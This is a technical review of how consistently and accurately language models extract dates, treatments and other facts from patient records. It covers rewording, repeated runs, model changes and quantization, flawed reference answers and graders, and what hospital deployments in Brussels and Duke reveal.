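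A model can be about equally accurate on two wordings of the same questions and still change many of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy changed by less than a point between the wordings, but its answer changed on more than half of the questions.

Most of the rewordings were mild. One version of the neoadjuvant question asks whether the patient "received" the therapy, and the other asks whether she was "a recipient" of it. A doctor might ask whether she had chemotherapy before her operation, which would be a much stronger test of consistency. Listing the permitted answers may also have made the replies more consistent.

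A few pairs of questions differ in meaning. The original question about tumour size asks for the maximum diameter of the largest tumour, while the rewording asks how wide the tumour is, so a different answer could be reasonable. The paper does not report consistency for each question, so it's unclear whether answers to questions about time were less consistent than answers to other questions.

### What asking twice would catch

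A hospital could check answers by asking every question twice, in different words, and sending the question to a person whenever the two answers differ. The published figures for Llama-3.1-70B show how well this would work.

The model got 78 of 1,664 answers wrong with the original wording. Its accuracy of 94.2% on the reworded questions is a rounded figure, which means 96 or 97 wrong answers. In 38 pairs, exactly one of the two answers was right. Let *a* be the number of errors that the rewording corrected and *b* the number of right answers that it turned into errors. With 96 errors on the reworded questions,

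$$a + b = 38, \qquad b - a = 96 - 78 = 18,$$

so *a* is 10 and *b* is 28. With 97 errors, *a* would be 9.5, which is impossible, so the true figure must be 96.

A consistency of 97.3% means 45 pairs had two different answers. One answer was right in 38 of these pairs, so both were wrong in the other seven.

| Original wording | Reworded | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,558 |
| Right | Wrong | 28 |
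| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 7 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 61 |

Asking twice would therefore flag 17 of the 78 errors and miss the other 61 (78%). If the errors on the two wordings were unrelated, only four or five questions would have been wrong both times (78 × 96 ÷ 1,664). In fact, 68 were, so most errors had little to do with the wording.

The check still helps find errors. A reviewer who reread the 45 records whose answers changed would find 17 errors in the original answers, while 45 answers picked at random would include about two. But the answers that stayed the same were wrong almost as often as all answers (3.8% compared with 4.7%), so agreement is little reassurance. These counts come from automatic grading, and an oncologist later accepted some of the 78 answers it had marked wrong.

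In 16 of the 38 pairs, the oncologist judged one answer right and the other a clinically significant error. For about one question in 100, a doctor would get either the right answer or such an error depending on which of two similar wordings they used.

Asking a different model would catch more errors than rewording the question. Qwen3-30B was right on 31 of the 78 questions that Llama-3.1-70B got wrong, so comparing the two models' answers would flag at least 31 errors. The comparison would also raise at least 35 false alarms, compared with 28 for rewording, and would miss up to 47 errors.

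### Rewriting the whole prompt

Larger changes to the prompt have a larger effect. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) compared three prompts for extracting the same information from American discharge summaries, using GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano (both 2026). One prompt described the task in prose, another told the model to quote its evidence first, and the third was a questionnaire.

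In one task, the models chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Switching between two prompts changed GPT-5.4's choice for about one note in eight and GPT-5.4-nano's choice for a quarter to a third of notes. Many of these changes were between overlapping categories, such as heart valve disease and other heart problems.

The models also had to mark 17 facts, such as whether the patient had been in shock, as "yes", "no" or "not documented". When answers differed between prompts, 69% of the differences were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Most differences were therefore about whether the problem was ruled out in the note or not mentioned, rather than whether it was recorded as present.

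Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two sets of answers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how common each answer is. Suppose one prompt returns "yes" only for the first of ten patients and another returns "yes" only for the second. They agree on eight patients out of ten, but chance would give 82% agreement, so kappa is −0.11. Kappa can therefore be low even when agreement is high, if one answer is very common. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, GPT-4 gave the same result in all three runs for 84% of the structured reports, yet kappa was about zero.

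Treating "no" and "not documented" as one answer raised the typical kappa for agreement between prompts from 0.68 to 0.91 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.69 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4 was therefore more consistent about whether a problem was present, but no better at distinguishing "no" from "not documented". On acute kidney injury, its kappa was 0.40 lower than GPT-5.4-nano's with three possible answers and 0.06 higher with two. The paper states in one passage that GPT-5.4 rarely confused "no" and "not documented", but these figures suggest the opposite.

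Missing information also reduced agreement in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, in which GPT-4o (2024) extracted data from research papers twice. The two runs agreed on 98% of the items that the source papers reported, but on only 77% of the items they didn't report. Patient records often don't mention treatments that never happened. The Finnish neoadjuvant question had no "unknown" option, so its answers may look more stable than they would in a study that needed one.

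Murin's three prompts probably agree more than independently written ones would, because an automated procedure rewrote the questionnaire prompt after it had often disagreed with the others. The rewrite reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin rules out random variation as a cause of the remaining differences because the temperature was zero, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers from models on shared servers, and the study doesn't report running the same prompt twice to check.

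### Running the same prompt again

Even at temperature zero, which should make the output repeatable, the same prompt can produce different text on a shared server. The server processes several users' requests together, and the way it groups them can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because the processor rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and everything written after it may change too.

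Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested whether current models answer a repeated prompt the same way. The prompts were about documents for blood glucose meters, not patient notes, but the task was similar. The model had to decide whether a document satisfied a requirement, did not, or left the matter unclear, and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day for two days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave differing results within the first day.

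| Model and service | Decision changed | Cited passage changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google (either service) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 |

A prompt counts as changed if any of its five runs differs, so the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree is lower than the share of prompts that changed. For GPT-6 Luna on Azure, that chance was 14%. The passages quoted as evidence varied more than the decisions, which matters to a reviewer who checks answers by reading those passages.

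Of the seven commercial models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero. The OpenAI models and the newer Claude models rejected the setting, and according to Google's documentation, it has no effect on Google's models. A hospital that uses one of these six models through a commercial service therefore can't turn off random decoding. Reducing the amount of reasoning made decisions less stable in seven of the eight cases Suzuki tested.

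Gemma 4 gave identical text each time a prompt was repeated, across all 700 runs, because Suzuki's server used a software feature that keeps the calculations the same however requests are grouped. With that feature off and eight requests arriving at once, the text changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and the decision changed on five. Turning the feature on made the run take 18% longer, a small slowdown for a hospital that needs to reproduce its results.

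Repeated runs on clinical text also show some variation. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to extract other illnesses and risk factors from the histories of 250 Spanish cancer patients, once a day for ten consecutive days. GPT-4 gave identical results all ten times for 76% of the reports, and GPT-3.5 did so for 59%. This measure is strict, because each report had more than a dozen values and a change in any one of them counted as a failure. Both models date from 2023.

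*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) also found differences between five runs when models removed identifying details from notes. The paper attributes these differences entirely to the hosting service, on the grounds that the temperature was set to zero. But it also reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not accept that setting, so random decoding may explain some of the variation.

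A model's answers can change between runs even when its overall scores are similar. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar scores, but between any two of them, 3% to 5% of the 408 labels differed. Repeating queries can reveal such changes, but *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that only 10 of 36 studies that tested models on radiology questions or recommendations did so.

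### Whether timelines stay the same

The most relevant repeat test for questions about the order of events comes from Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*. They used language models to turn 2,139 published reports on patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into lists of findings. Each finding has a time in hours before or after admission, so a "three-day history of fever" becomes a fever at −72 hours.

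To test stability, they ran four models five times each on ten reports, with a different random seed for each run, and compared the later runs with the first. The table gives the share of findings that reappeared, the agreement on their order, and a score for how close the times were (1 is perfect). The last column shows how many of the findings marked by clinicians each model found in a larger set of 40 reports.

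| Model | Findings repeated | Same order | Closeness of times | Clinicians' findings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.94–0.95 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.76 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.83–0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.79 |

GPT-5 changed the order of roughly 4% to 8% of pairs of findings between runs. Many of these pairs were probably close together in time, since a model is less likely to swap events that were months apart. The order of chemotherapy and surgery should therefore be more stable than the order of two symptoms on the same day, but the study did not test this.

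Llama's order was perfectly stable, but its times were the least stable of the four. This can happen if a timeline stretches or shrinks between runs. For example, one run might place a fever 72 hours before admission and a rash 24 hours before, while another gives 48 and 12. Both timelines correctly place the fever first, but only the second has it starting within 60 hours of admission.

Llama repeated its findings the most consistently of the four models, but it missed about a quarter of the findings that clinicians had marked. Noroozizadeh and Weiss warn that stable output does not prove clinical correctness. They also found that the main problem was real findings with the wrong time, and a model can repeat a wrong time in every run.

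### Replacing the model

Changing the model usually alters more answers than changing the prompt. When Murin kept the prompt the same and replaced GPT-5.4-nano with GPT-5.4, the answer for the main reason for admission changed in 46% to 48% of notes. Rewriting the prompt for GPT-5.4 changed about a quarter as many. The two models differ greatly in size, so an ordinary version update would probably change fewer answers.

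Models with nearly equal scores can still give different answers. If a hospital with records like the Finnish ones switched from Llama-3.1-70B to Qwen3-30B halfway through a study, the accuracy would barely change, but 4% of the answers would go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

A hosted model's answers can also change even if its name stays the same. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same decisions in all five runs on each day, but one or two of the 70 decisions differed between the two days. A hospital that tested the model on only one day would have concluded that its decisions were stable.

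### Compressing the model

Hospitals that run their own models often compress them by quantization, which stores the model's weights (its trained numbers) at lower precision. The models tested on the Finnish questions normally use 16 bits per weight. A weight can take at most 256 values with 8 bits and 16 values with 4 bits. Quantizing Llama-3.1-70B to 4 bits cut its peak memory use from 148 GB to 54 GB. The table shows accuracy on the Finnish questions.

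| Model | 16 bits (%) | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3 | 65.1 | 92.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9 | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8 | 11.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1 | 91.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Saukkoriipi and colleagues recommend 4-bit versions as practical and describe the loss as modest for most models. That description is fair for Qwen3-30B and Gemma-3-27B, but Llama-3.3-70B made about three times as many errors at 4 bits as at 16.

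It is strange that the large Llama models did far worse at 8 bits than at 4. Qin (2024), in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, offers a likely explanation. In a common 8-bit method, all the weights in a row share one scale, which the largest weight sets:

$$\text{step} = \frac{\text{largest weight}}{127}.$$

Qin found a few weights as large as 93 in the early layers of Llama-3-70B. A weight of 93 makes the rounding step for its row 0.73, so every weight in that row smaller than about 0.37 is rounded to zero. In the corresponding part of Llama-3-8B, the largest weight is only 0.05 and the step is 0.0004. Llama-3.1-70B has the same outliers, and models fine-tuned from Llama-3-70B were just as vulnerable. Rounding weights in smaller groups in fewer than 3% of the layers restored nearly all the accuracy.

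The Finnish researchers used different 8-bit software and did not investigate the cause, so the explanation is unconfirmed for their results. It would fit the better 4-bit scores, because that software normally scales 4-bit weights in small blocks, where an outlier affects only the other weights in its block. It does not explain why the Finnish-adapted Llama-Poro-2-8B also fell from 70.2% to 46.6% at 8 bits, since Qin found no such problem in Llama models of that size.

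In other tests, quantizing a model to 8 bits also usually had little effect on its score, but there were exceptions. In *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.710 on one task at full precision, 0.709 at 8 bits and 0.704 at 4 bits. On another task, Phi-4's score fell from 0.610 at full precision to 0.532 at 8 bits, but was 0.602 at 4 bits.

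Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on medical questions. On the multiple-choice tests, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score when compressed to 8 bits, but BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% on one test at 4 bits. That loss is hard to interpret because both scores, 21.3% before and 17.1% after, were below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Meditron-7B scored exactly 50% on another test at every precision, but so would a model that always gave the same answer, because each of the two possible answers was correct for half the items. None of these questions required reading a patient's record, so a hospital would need to test the compressed model on its own notes.

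### Whether confidence gives a warning

If wrong answers came with low confidence, staff could check only those. Calibration tests part of this idea by comparing confidence with accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

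Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 95% and it gets 90% right, a gap of 0.05. On the other 40 its confidence is 65% and it gets 80% right, a gap of 0.15. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

In the Finnish runs that gave each permitted answer a probability, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B were almost equally accurate (95.7% and 95.0%), but their calibration errors were 0.123 and 0.039. Llama-3.1-70B was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 83%, and Llama-3.3-70B was slightly overconfident, with an average of about 99%.

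Llama-3.3-70B's lower error does not mean that its confidence scores are better for identifying wrong answers. Its average confidence was so close to 100% that even its wrong answers must have averaged at least about 75%. Llama-3.1-70B's confidence was too low on average, but its scores could still separate right answers from wrong ones if the wrong ones scored even lower. In that case, a hospital could choose a suitable cut-off from a few hundred checked answers.

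Calibration error does not show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. A model that was right 95% of the time and always reported 95% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. A more useful figure is how many of the errors fall among the least confident 5% or 10% of answers, which the Finnish paper does not report.

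## What clinicians' rechecks and hospital use reveal

An accuracy score is reliable only if the reference answers are correct. When clinicians rechecked reference answers, they found faults in about 7.5% of the values in one study and in more than half of the answers in another. In the Finnish study, an oncologist judged that most of the best model's real errors could affect a patient's care. Hospitals now use language models on live records, but they have published far more about how often staff use them than about their accuracy.

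### One oncologist, two readings

A single oncologist set the Finnish reference answers, then answered the questions again two months later without seeing the first set. The two sets matched on 1,685 of 1,927 questions (87.4%), and Saukkoriipi and colleagues dropped the other 242.

Dropping the 242 questions that the oncologist answered inconsistently made the remaining references more reliable, but it probably also made the test easier. An oncologist is most likely to change an answer when the record is ambiguous, and a model is likely to have trouble with the same records. Llama-3.1-70B's published accuracy of 95.3% excludes those questions. If it had got only half of them right, which is a guess, its accuracy on the whole set would have been 89.6%.

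The dropped questions may have been about measurements more often than about time. The questions on receptor percentages and Ki-67 cover only 45 to 51 patients each, although about 72 had invasive cancer. The neoadjuvant question, which depends on time, covers 75 patients, so few can have been dropped from it.

Repeating the labels also can't reveal a mistake that the oncologist made both times. A second oncologist might have caught some of those.

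### References that software wrote

The reference answers in *ClinicalBench* were much worse. A language model wrote them from facts that extraction software had pulled out of the notes, and Stinard then corrected 54 of the 400 after a small pilot. In a later audit of 120 questions, Stinard rated 56% of the reference answers less than fully correct. Two outside physicians reviewed a smaller set and put the share above 60%.

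The audit covered two answers from Claude Opus 4.6 to each question, one without the record and one with EpiKG, and Stinard rated the reference each time. The table shows the results by type of question. The last column is the share of the model's answers that Stinard considered safe.

| Type of question | Ratings | Defective references (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between admissions | 31 | 100 | 16.1 |
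| Historical | 30 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| Current state | 30 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Negation | 10 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Sequence | 40 | 50.0 | 87.5 |
| Conditional | 20 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Duration | 20 | 35.0 | 90.0 |
| Family history | 20 | 30.0 | 95.0 |

The largest group of errors came from misreading assertion status. The software took "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure was over, the same mistake Opus made with "history of depression". It also read "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as doubt about whether the patient had swelling, when only the cause was in doubt.

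For eight questions, the reference answer put two events in an order that the chart did not support. In some of these, both conditions appeared in the same admission and nothing in the chart dated either one. A model that correctly answered that the order was unknown would have been marked wrong.

Every reference answer to the questions about change compared the wrong lists of drugs, mixing drugs that patients received only in hospital, such as heparin, with the prescriptions they took home. This casts doubt on EpiKG's best result, a score of 29 out of 30 from the automatic grader on these questions. Stinard, a physician, reviewed 15 of the 30 answers and found none fully correct and seven partly correct. EpiKG and the reference answers seem to rely on the same kind of extraction software, so the high score may largely reflect a shared mistake.

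### Word matching as a grader

The keyword grader in *ClinicalBench* agreed with Stinard on 130 of 240 answers, or 54.2%. Chance alone would produce about 44% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.18.

The grader rejected 97 answers that Stinard accepted and accepted 13 that Stinard rejected. Most of these errors came from an incorrect reference. But even when the reference was correct, agreement rose only to 64%, so the keyword matching also caused errors.

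The grader failed in much the same ways as word searches of patient records. One version of EpiKG, which used no language model, returned "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" for nearly every question. It scored 99.1% on negation because the grader counted the "No" as a denial that the patient had the condition. The grader also counts "NOT FOUND IN CURRENT RECORDS" as confirmation that a condition is current.

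Changing the grader could move a score more than changing the model. An earlier version of the grader gave credit to some replies that only said the notes had too little information. When Stinard fixed this, Opus's score without the record fell from about 50% to 21.8% on the same answers, and its score with EpiKG fell from about 76% to 68.5%.

In a pilot with 30 answers, a language model, Opus, agreed with the physician on 57% and the keyword grader did so on 47%, a difference of only three answers. Even a better grader can't correct errors caused by a wrong reference.

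The Finnish study also graded replies by matching words, but misgrading was less likely because the permitted answers came from a fixed list. The grader accepted a reply only if it contained the right option and no wrong one.

### Three physicians, one hundred answers

Physicians can judge an answer without relying on the reference, but they may disagree with each other. Opus answered 50 questions twice, once without the record and once with EpiKG. Stinard and the two outside physicians each rated all 100 answers without knowing which ones came from EpiKG.

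| Rater | Correct without the record (of 50) | Correct with EpiKG (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 14 | 32 |
| Outside senior physician | 12 | 27 |
| Outside resident | 32 | 33 |

The two senior physicians saw a large benefit from EpiKG, but the resident, the only rater with no earlier connection to Stinard, saw almost none. Part of the disagreement was about borderline answers. The resident rated only ten answers "partly correct", compared with 29 for the outside senior physician, and apparently counted many of the others as correct. Without a record, a model often replies that it can't tell, and physicians can reasonably differ on whether that is correct.

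The main result in *ClinicalBench* counts an answer as correct only if both outside physicians accepted it. Under that rule, Opus was right on 24% of questions without the record and 46% with EpiKG. If one acceptance is enough, the figures are 64% and 74%. Stinard made the strict rule the main one only after the results were known. Opus scored higher with EpiKG under both rules, but the rules lead to very different estimates of how often a hospital could rely on the answers.

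### Mistakes in routine hospital data

Some studies score models against data that hospital staff already entered, which saves labelling the notes again. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, tested how reliable such data is. They used Llama-3.1-8B (2024) to fill in 61 items per patient from German notes on radiotherapy for prostate cancer. For the ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the values staff had entered and changed about 7.5% of them. A model that read every note perfectly would therefore have scored about 92.5% against the original entries.

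Most corrections were to the date of diagnosis or the date of the first rating on the ECOG scale, which measures how well a patient copes with daily life. Staff sometimes had several dates to choose from, or only a month and a year.

The model had trouble with the same dates. Even after the corrections, it matched the diagnosis date for only five of the ten test patients. For one patient it gave no real date, and for the other four it gave the right year but the wrong day or month. All four would have counted as correct under the one-year allowance in the Paris diabetes study, but an error of a few months can reverse the apparent order of chemotherapy and surgery.

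Missing entries can also make a model look worse than it is. Among the 90 patients used for development, the database had no first ECOG date for 24, but the notes of 23 of them contained one. Nachbar and colleagues' table shows that the model gave the correct date for only 14 of these 23, although they credit it with finding these dates. All 14 counted as mismatches because the reference was blank. The larger Llama-3.1-70B filled in more of the blank fields, and some of those extra values may have been right, but it scored slightly lower than the small model (82.2% against 83.6%).

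Labels that people make specifically for a study can also be hard to interpret. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, compared 46 older models on 29 conditions. A medical student labelled all the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled all those from another, both supervised by a senior radiologist. According to these labels, 26.5% of patients at one hospital and 0.6% at the other had anaemia from blood loss. The hospitals treat different patients, but the student and the resident may also have applied different standards. Because each hospital's notes had only one reader, the two explanations can't be separated.

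The best models in that study, from four different families, all had F1 scores between 70% and 73%. Such similar scores could mean that some conditions are hard for every model, or that the same doubtful labels limited every model's score.

### How serious the errors were

An accuracy score counts a slightly wrong percentage the same as a missed metastasis. To judge severity, the Finnish oncologist reviewed the 78 Llama-3.1-70B answers that the grader had marked wrong. The oncologist could see the record but not the reference answers. An error counted as clinically significant if it could influence diagnosis, treatment or other care.

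| Oncologist's judgement | Answers | Share of all 1,664 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9 |
| Clinically insignificant error | 15 | 0.9 |
| Clinically significant error | 48 | 2.9 |

The model's accuracy rises from 95.3% to 96.2% when the 15 correct answers that had been marked wrong are counted as correct. In each case, either the grader misread the reply or the reference answer was wrong or debatable. Where the reference answer was wrong, the oncologist had made the same mistake on both readings.

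Of the 63 real errors, 48 (about three-quarters) were clinically significant. This share is high, but most of the 21 questions are about facts that help determine treatment, such as whether the cancer has spread. A significant error could matter but would not necessarily have harmed a patient, because a doctor would normally check the pathology report before starting treatment. The paper does not break down the 48 errors by question, so it doesn't show whether errors about time were more serious than others.

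The oncologist did not give the 1,586 answers marked correct the same review. Saukkoriipi and colleagues don't explain why, but workload is a likely reason, since there were twenty times as many of these answers. The oncologist had also set the reference answers, so a second review would probably have confirmed most of the answers marked correct.

Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, because the review misses wrong answers that were marked correct for matching a wrong reference. If 1% of the 1,586 answers were like this, there would be 16 undetected errors, enough to offset the 15 answers that the review changed to correct. A different oncologist could test this by checking a random sample of the answers marked correct. If a sample of 200 contained no errors, the true error rate among these answers would very probably be below 1.5%.

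In the *ClinicalBench* audit, Stinard judged ten of 240 answers potentially harmful, seven given without the record and three given with EpiKG. In one of them, the model said that a patient was not to be resuscitated, although the chart called for full resuscitation. EpiKG raised the share of helpful answers from 31% to 68%, but the share of misleading answers was 15% both with and without it.

Three of the 31 answers about change were potentially harmful, but none of those about sequence or duration were. A wrong list of changed drugs can lead directly to a wrong prescription, while getting the order of two old conditions wrong often makes no difference to treatment. Many of the sequences in this test were about conditions rather than treatments, and the order of chemotherapy and surgery, for example, may matter more.

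Errors in longer texts are more common but usually milder. Kornblith (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 (2023) summarised 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of the summaries, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant. The average potential for harm was only 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and three errors scored 4 or more. A summary contains many statements, so it has many chances to include a minor error, whereas each Finnish answer was a single fact the researchers had chosen for its importance.

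### What usage figures can show

The Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels has built an assistant into Epic, its electronic record system. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B (2025) on the hospital's own computers. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, report that 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations in the five months after its release to the whole hospital. More than half of these users used it at least once a week.

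These figures show that many staff found the assistant worth using, but not how often it was right, because someone who doesn't notice a wrong date has no reason to stop using it.

Users' ratings are not much more informative. During a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, users rated 47 of the 815 assistant answers they could rate, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The error rate would be about 3% if all the unrated answers were right and 97% if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range.

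A rating doesn't always show whether an answer was correct. One physician gave a positive rating but commented that the assistant had misreported an eye operation described in a letter. Another reported that the assistant had invented a statement that the patient was being considered for palliative care. The doctors were in fact considering it, but nobody had written it down yet.

Users gave less feedback after the pilot, which Griot and colleagues attribute to the assistant becoming routine. Users may also have complained less because the answers improved or because they had learned to work around the errors. The hospital would need to check a random sample of answers to find out.

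Duke University's health system has published more about accuracy. In 11 months, 2,635 people there used its record search tool, Scout, for 80,465 tasks, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. Before the wide release, a randomised trial found that Scout cut task time by 38% and that answers produced with it were not meaningfully less accurate than answers produced without it. Reviewers checked 187 claims from Scout and found none that were made up.

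The researchers found no invented claims among 187, which is good evidence that they are rare, though the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. But a claim can cite a real note and still give the wrong date, or report a drug the patient has since stopped. The researchers did not measure accuracy again after the wider release.

Duke also has rules for prompts that users save and share. Before up to five people can share a prompt, it must succeed in more than 85% of cases on at least five patients. If it is tested on exactly five, it must succeed on all of them, since four out of five is only 80%. A prompt that fails for one patient in three would still pass this test 13% of the time. Prompts for six to 20 users need at least 30 test runs, which is a much better safeguard. By August 2026, users had run 752 saved prompts, two of which were approved for use across the health system.

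### Errors of date and order in working systems

Some problems that hospitals report involve time. One physician in Brussels complained that the assistant "does not properly sequence the timeline" and confused a current blood clot with past treatment to prevent clotting. The physician suggested directing users to Epic's chronology when they ask about past treatments. Another negative rating included the comment that the patient had received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, which the assistant had apparently missed or denied. Two comments aren't enough to establish how common such errors are, but either kind of error could lead to a wrong answer about neoadjuvant therapy.

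Limits on the input may cause some of these omissions. For each question, the Brussels assistant receives up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, totaling at most 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words. The records available to American emergency doctors are typically about seven times that length.

In mid-2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window. Searches of the entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the last 30 days.

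A two-year search of the six-line record on 9 September 2021 would return only the follow-up note written that day. The note describes the 2012 cancer and records that the patient had no neoadjuvant therapy then. The docetaxel and the operation of 2019 are just outside the window. A model could correctly reply that it found no neoadjuvant therapy since 2015, and a doctor who forgot the window would wrongly conclude that the patient had received none in that time.

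A model can also choose the wrong time window. *EHR-MCP* (2025) connected GPT-4.1 (2025) to a hospital's record system through search tools, to find information for treating infections. The model was almost perfect on tasks that needed one search. On harder tasks, it sometimes searched the wrong period when the question did not specify dates, or failed to find the latest entry in a long list of antibiotic doses. Ordinary code could prevent the second error by sorting the entries by date. Preventing the first requires the user to specify a period or the software to ask for one.

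In April 2026, clinicians testing Duke's prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write doses could spot the mistake. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies drug information word for word and never calculates a dose.

The clinicians caught this error before any affected summary reached a patient's chart because they were checking answers against the notes. Users might never have reported it, since an incorrect date can look as plausible as an incorrect dose. Hospitals are therefore unlikely to learn how often their assistants get dates wrong unless they also check answers against the notes.
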